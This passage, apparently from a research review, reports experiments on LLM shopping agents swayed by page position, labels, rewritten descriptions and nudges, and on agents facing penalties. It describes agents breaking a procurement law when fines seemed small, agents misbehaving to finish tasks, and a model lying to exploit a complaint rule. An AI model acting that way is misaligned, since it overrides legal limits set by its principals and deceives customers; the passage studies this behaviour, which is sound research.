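| Add an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The best intervention depends on the model. A seller who could change only one thing would choose the top row for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but the "Overall Pick" label for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models also tended to choose from different columns.

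In a separate test, the products were identical except that one was cheaper. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper product 9.3 per cent of the time when the discount was 1 per cent, and 1.2 per cent when it was 10 per cent. For the older Claude Sonnet 3.5, the failure rate fell from 63.7 to 32.5 per cent. Both models made fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more, as the softmax rule predicts.

But the rule fitted to the varied products overestimates how often the model makes these errors. With GPT-4.1's fitted weight on price, a 1 per cent discount hardly changes a product's value, so the rule predicts that the model will miss the cheaper product about 87 per cent of the time. The noise in this fit probably reflects how the model weighs many differences between products, and most of it disappears when only the price differs. A user who relied on this fit would greatly underestimate the effect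 of a small discount on an otherwise identical product.

Instructions changed some of the agents' tendencies but not others. Neither telling the agents to ignore position nor replacing the web page with a plain text list did much to reduce the effect of position. When the instructions also told the agents to prioritise price, they became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but position still mattered. Allouah and colleagues suggest that reducing this bias will probably require redesigning the shop. For example, shuffling the products for each visit would stop the bias from favouring particular sellers, although each purchase would still depend partly on position.

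Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to the agents. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the description of one product in each category without inventing features. On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, and the rest raised the product's share by 9 to 24 points. The fitted rule could not have predicted which rewrites would work, because it had no term for the wording of a description.

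A model update can undo an intervention. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, demand shifted between products and the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row. A seller who had aimed for the bottom row would have been worse off after the update.

### How strong a nudge is

An intervention that changes nearly every choice can still be weak. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, offered language models two similar products, one with an extra sentence in its description, such as "Only a few left in stock". They then raised the price of the product with the extra sentence until the model chose it only half the time. The size of the price rise measures how strong the sentence is.

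When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product with the extra sentence at least 95 per cent of the time for each of six sentences. A price rise of 1.6 per cent was enough to cancel the effect of the weakest sentence, while cancelling the strongest took a rise of 21.4 per cent. When two products are otherwise nearly equal, even a slight preference can decide almost every choice.

A single softmax rule does not easily explain one of the comparisons. GPT-4o chose a product described as scarce 95 per cent of the time. It chose a product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" 72 per cent of the time when the competing product's description gave the same fact as a 10 per cent return rate. Yet a price rise of 1.6 per cent cancelled the effect of the scarcity claim, while the "9 out of 10" claim needed a rise of 22.3 per cent. If each claim added a fixed amount of value, the scarcity claim would have needed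 the larger rise. The "9 out of 10" claim may work very well for some products or positions on the page and hardly at all for others.

The price difference needed to offset a sentence's effect also depends on how sensitive the model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44 per cent of the time when the prices differed by 10 per cent. It continued to favour products with some sentences even after their price had more than doubled. Removing such a sentence would work better than discounting the other product.

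More reasoning doesn't always make agents harder to influence. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested 3,600 agents based on six models in a simulated grocery shop. Without a nudge, agents chose the target product half the time. When the product was preselected, they kept it about 92 per cent of the time without reasoning and 86 per cent with a high level of reasoning. When it was described as having the highest customer satisfaction, they chose it 96 per cent of the time without reasoning and 98 per cent with a high level.

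A user who wants to protect an agent from preselected options could therefore raise its reasoning level, especially with a model like Gemini 3.5 Flash, where the share fell from 84 to 48 per cent. This would also slightly increase the influence of satisfaction claims, which is not necessarily an error, since customer satisfaction is useful information when the user has stated no preference.

Some nudges weaken when following them means giving something up. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), a bare group label shifted how GPT-4.1 mini divided points by 6.2 points out of 10 when the model gave up nothing by its choice. When the choice required a sacrifice, the effect fell to 1.8 points. A test without consequences can therefore exaggerate how much a label will matter in real use.

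### When a fine makes violations more common

Every model in the table of interventions assumes that a penalty either discourages an action or has no effect. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports penalties that made an action more likely. In the experiment, 12 language models had to buy office supplies under a law that required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

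When the prompt stated the law as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed in every trial. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed in 34 per cent of trials. When an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, it again obeyed in every trial. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed in all three cases. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, but several other models also obeyed less often when the prompt mentioned a small fine.

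Okamoto and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, and more parents came late. A fine can make a prohibited act seem like something one may pay to do. But the prompt also said that audits were unlikely, so the agents may have learned that the risk was lower than they had assumed. An experimenter could separate these explanations by testing one prompt that states the fine without mentioning audits and another that says audits are unlikely without stating the fine. If the agents are treating the fine as a price, leaving out the amount should help. If they are responding to the low risk, the user would do better to make audits more frequent and say so.

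The models also responded differently to other interventions. News that another company had paid a fine raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8 to 92 per cent, but raised GLM 4.7 Flash's by only 11 points, which could be due to chance. An instruction to follow the law whatever the user asked raised average compliance under pressure by 76 points for Grok and 7 for GLM. An urgent deadline was the most effective way to get the models to break the rule. When the law was stated as a fact, with a small fine and no instruction to follow it, no model obeyed in more than 9 per cent of trials.

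A penalty can also fail because it does not conflict with what the agent wants. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and continued to break the rules. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict, so a larger sanction of the same kind might have encouraged it further. Changing the profile would have addressed the cause.

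Penalties that work on people do not always work on language models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated an experiment in which players contribute tokens to a common fund. When players could punish one another, people's contributions in the final round were about 12 tokens higher, while the language models' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens.

A payoff's size relative to the others may matter more than its absolute size. In the cooperation games of *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), multiplying every payoff by the same factor made no real difference to the models' decisions, but raising only the benefit of cooperation made them more willing to cooperate. Higher stakes did reduce misbehaviour in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), where agents faced a conflict between finishing a task and following rules. They misbehaved in 88.2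 per cent of cases when the worst outcome was a minor fine, and still did so in 70.3 per cent when lives or major losses were at risk.

The form of a penalty can matter as much as its size. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested rules that lower a seller's reputation when customers complain, with some tolerance for false complaints. A perfectly rational seller would lie only as much as the tolerance allowed, causing harm of 0.023 on the study's scale. A language model told to exploit the rule lied far more and caused much more harm.

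The harm was 0.24 to 0.35 under a rule that charged the seller for every complaint above the expected number. Under a rule that penalized the seller only when complaints crossed a threshold, the harm was 0.52 to 0.71, because the seller could keep making sales between penalties. A designer who planned only for the rational seller would have underestimated the harm at least tenfold.
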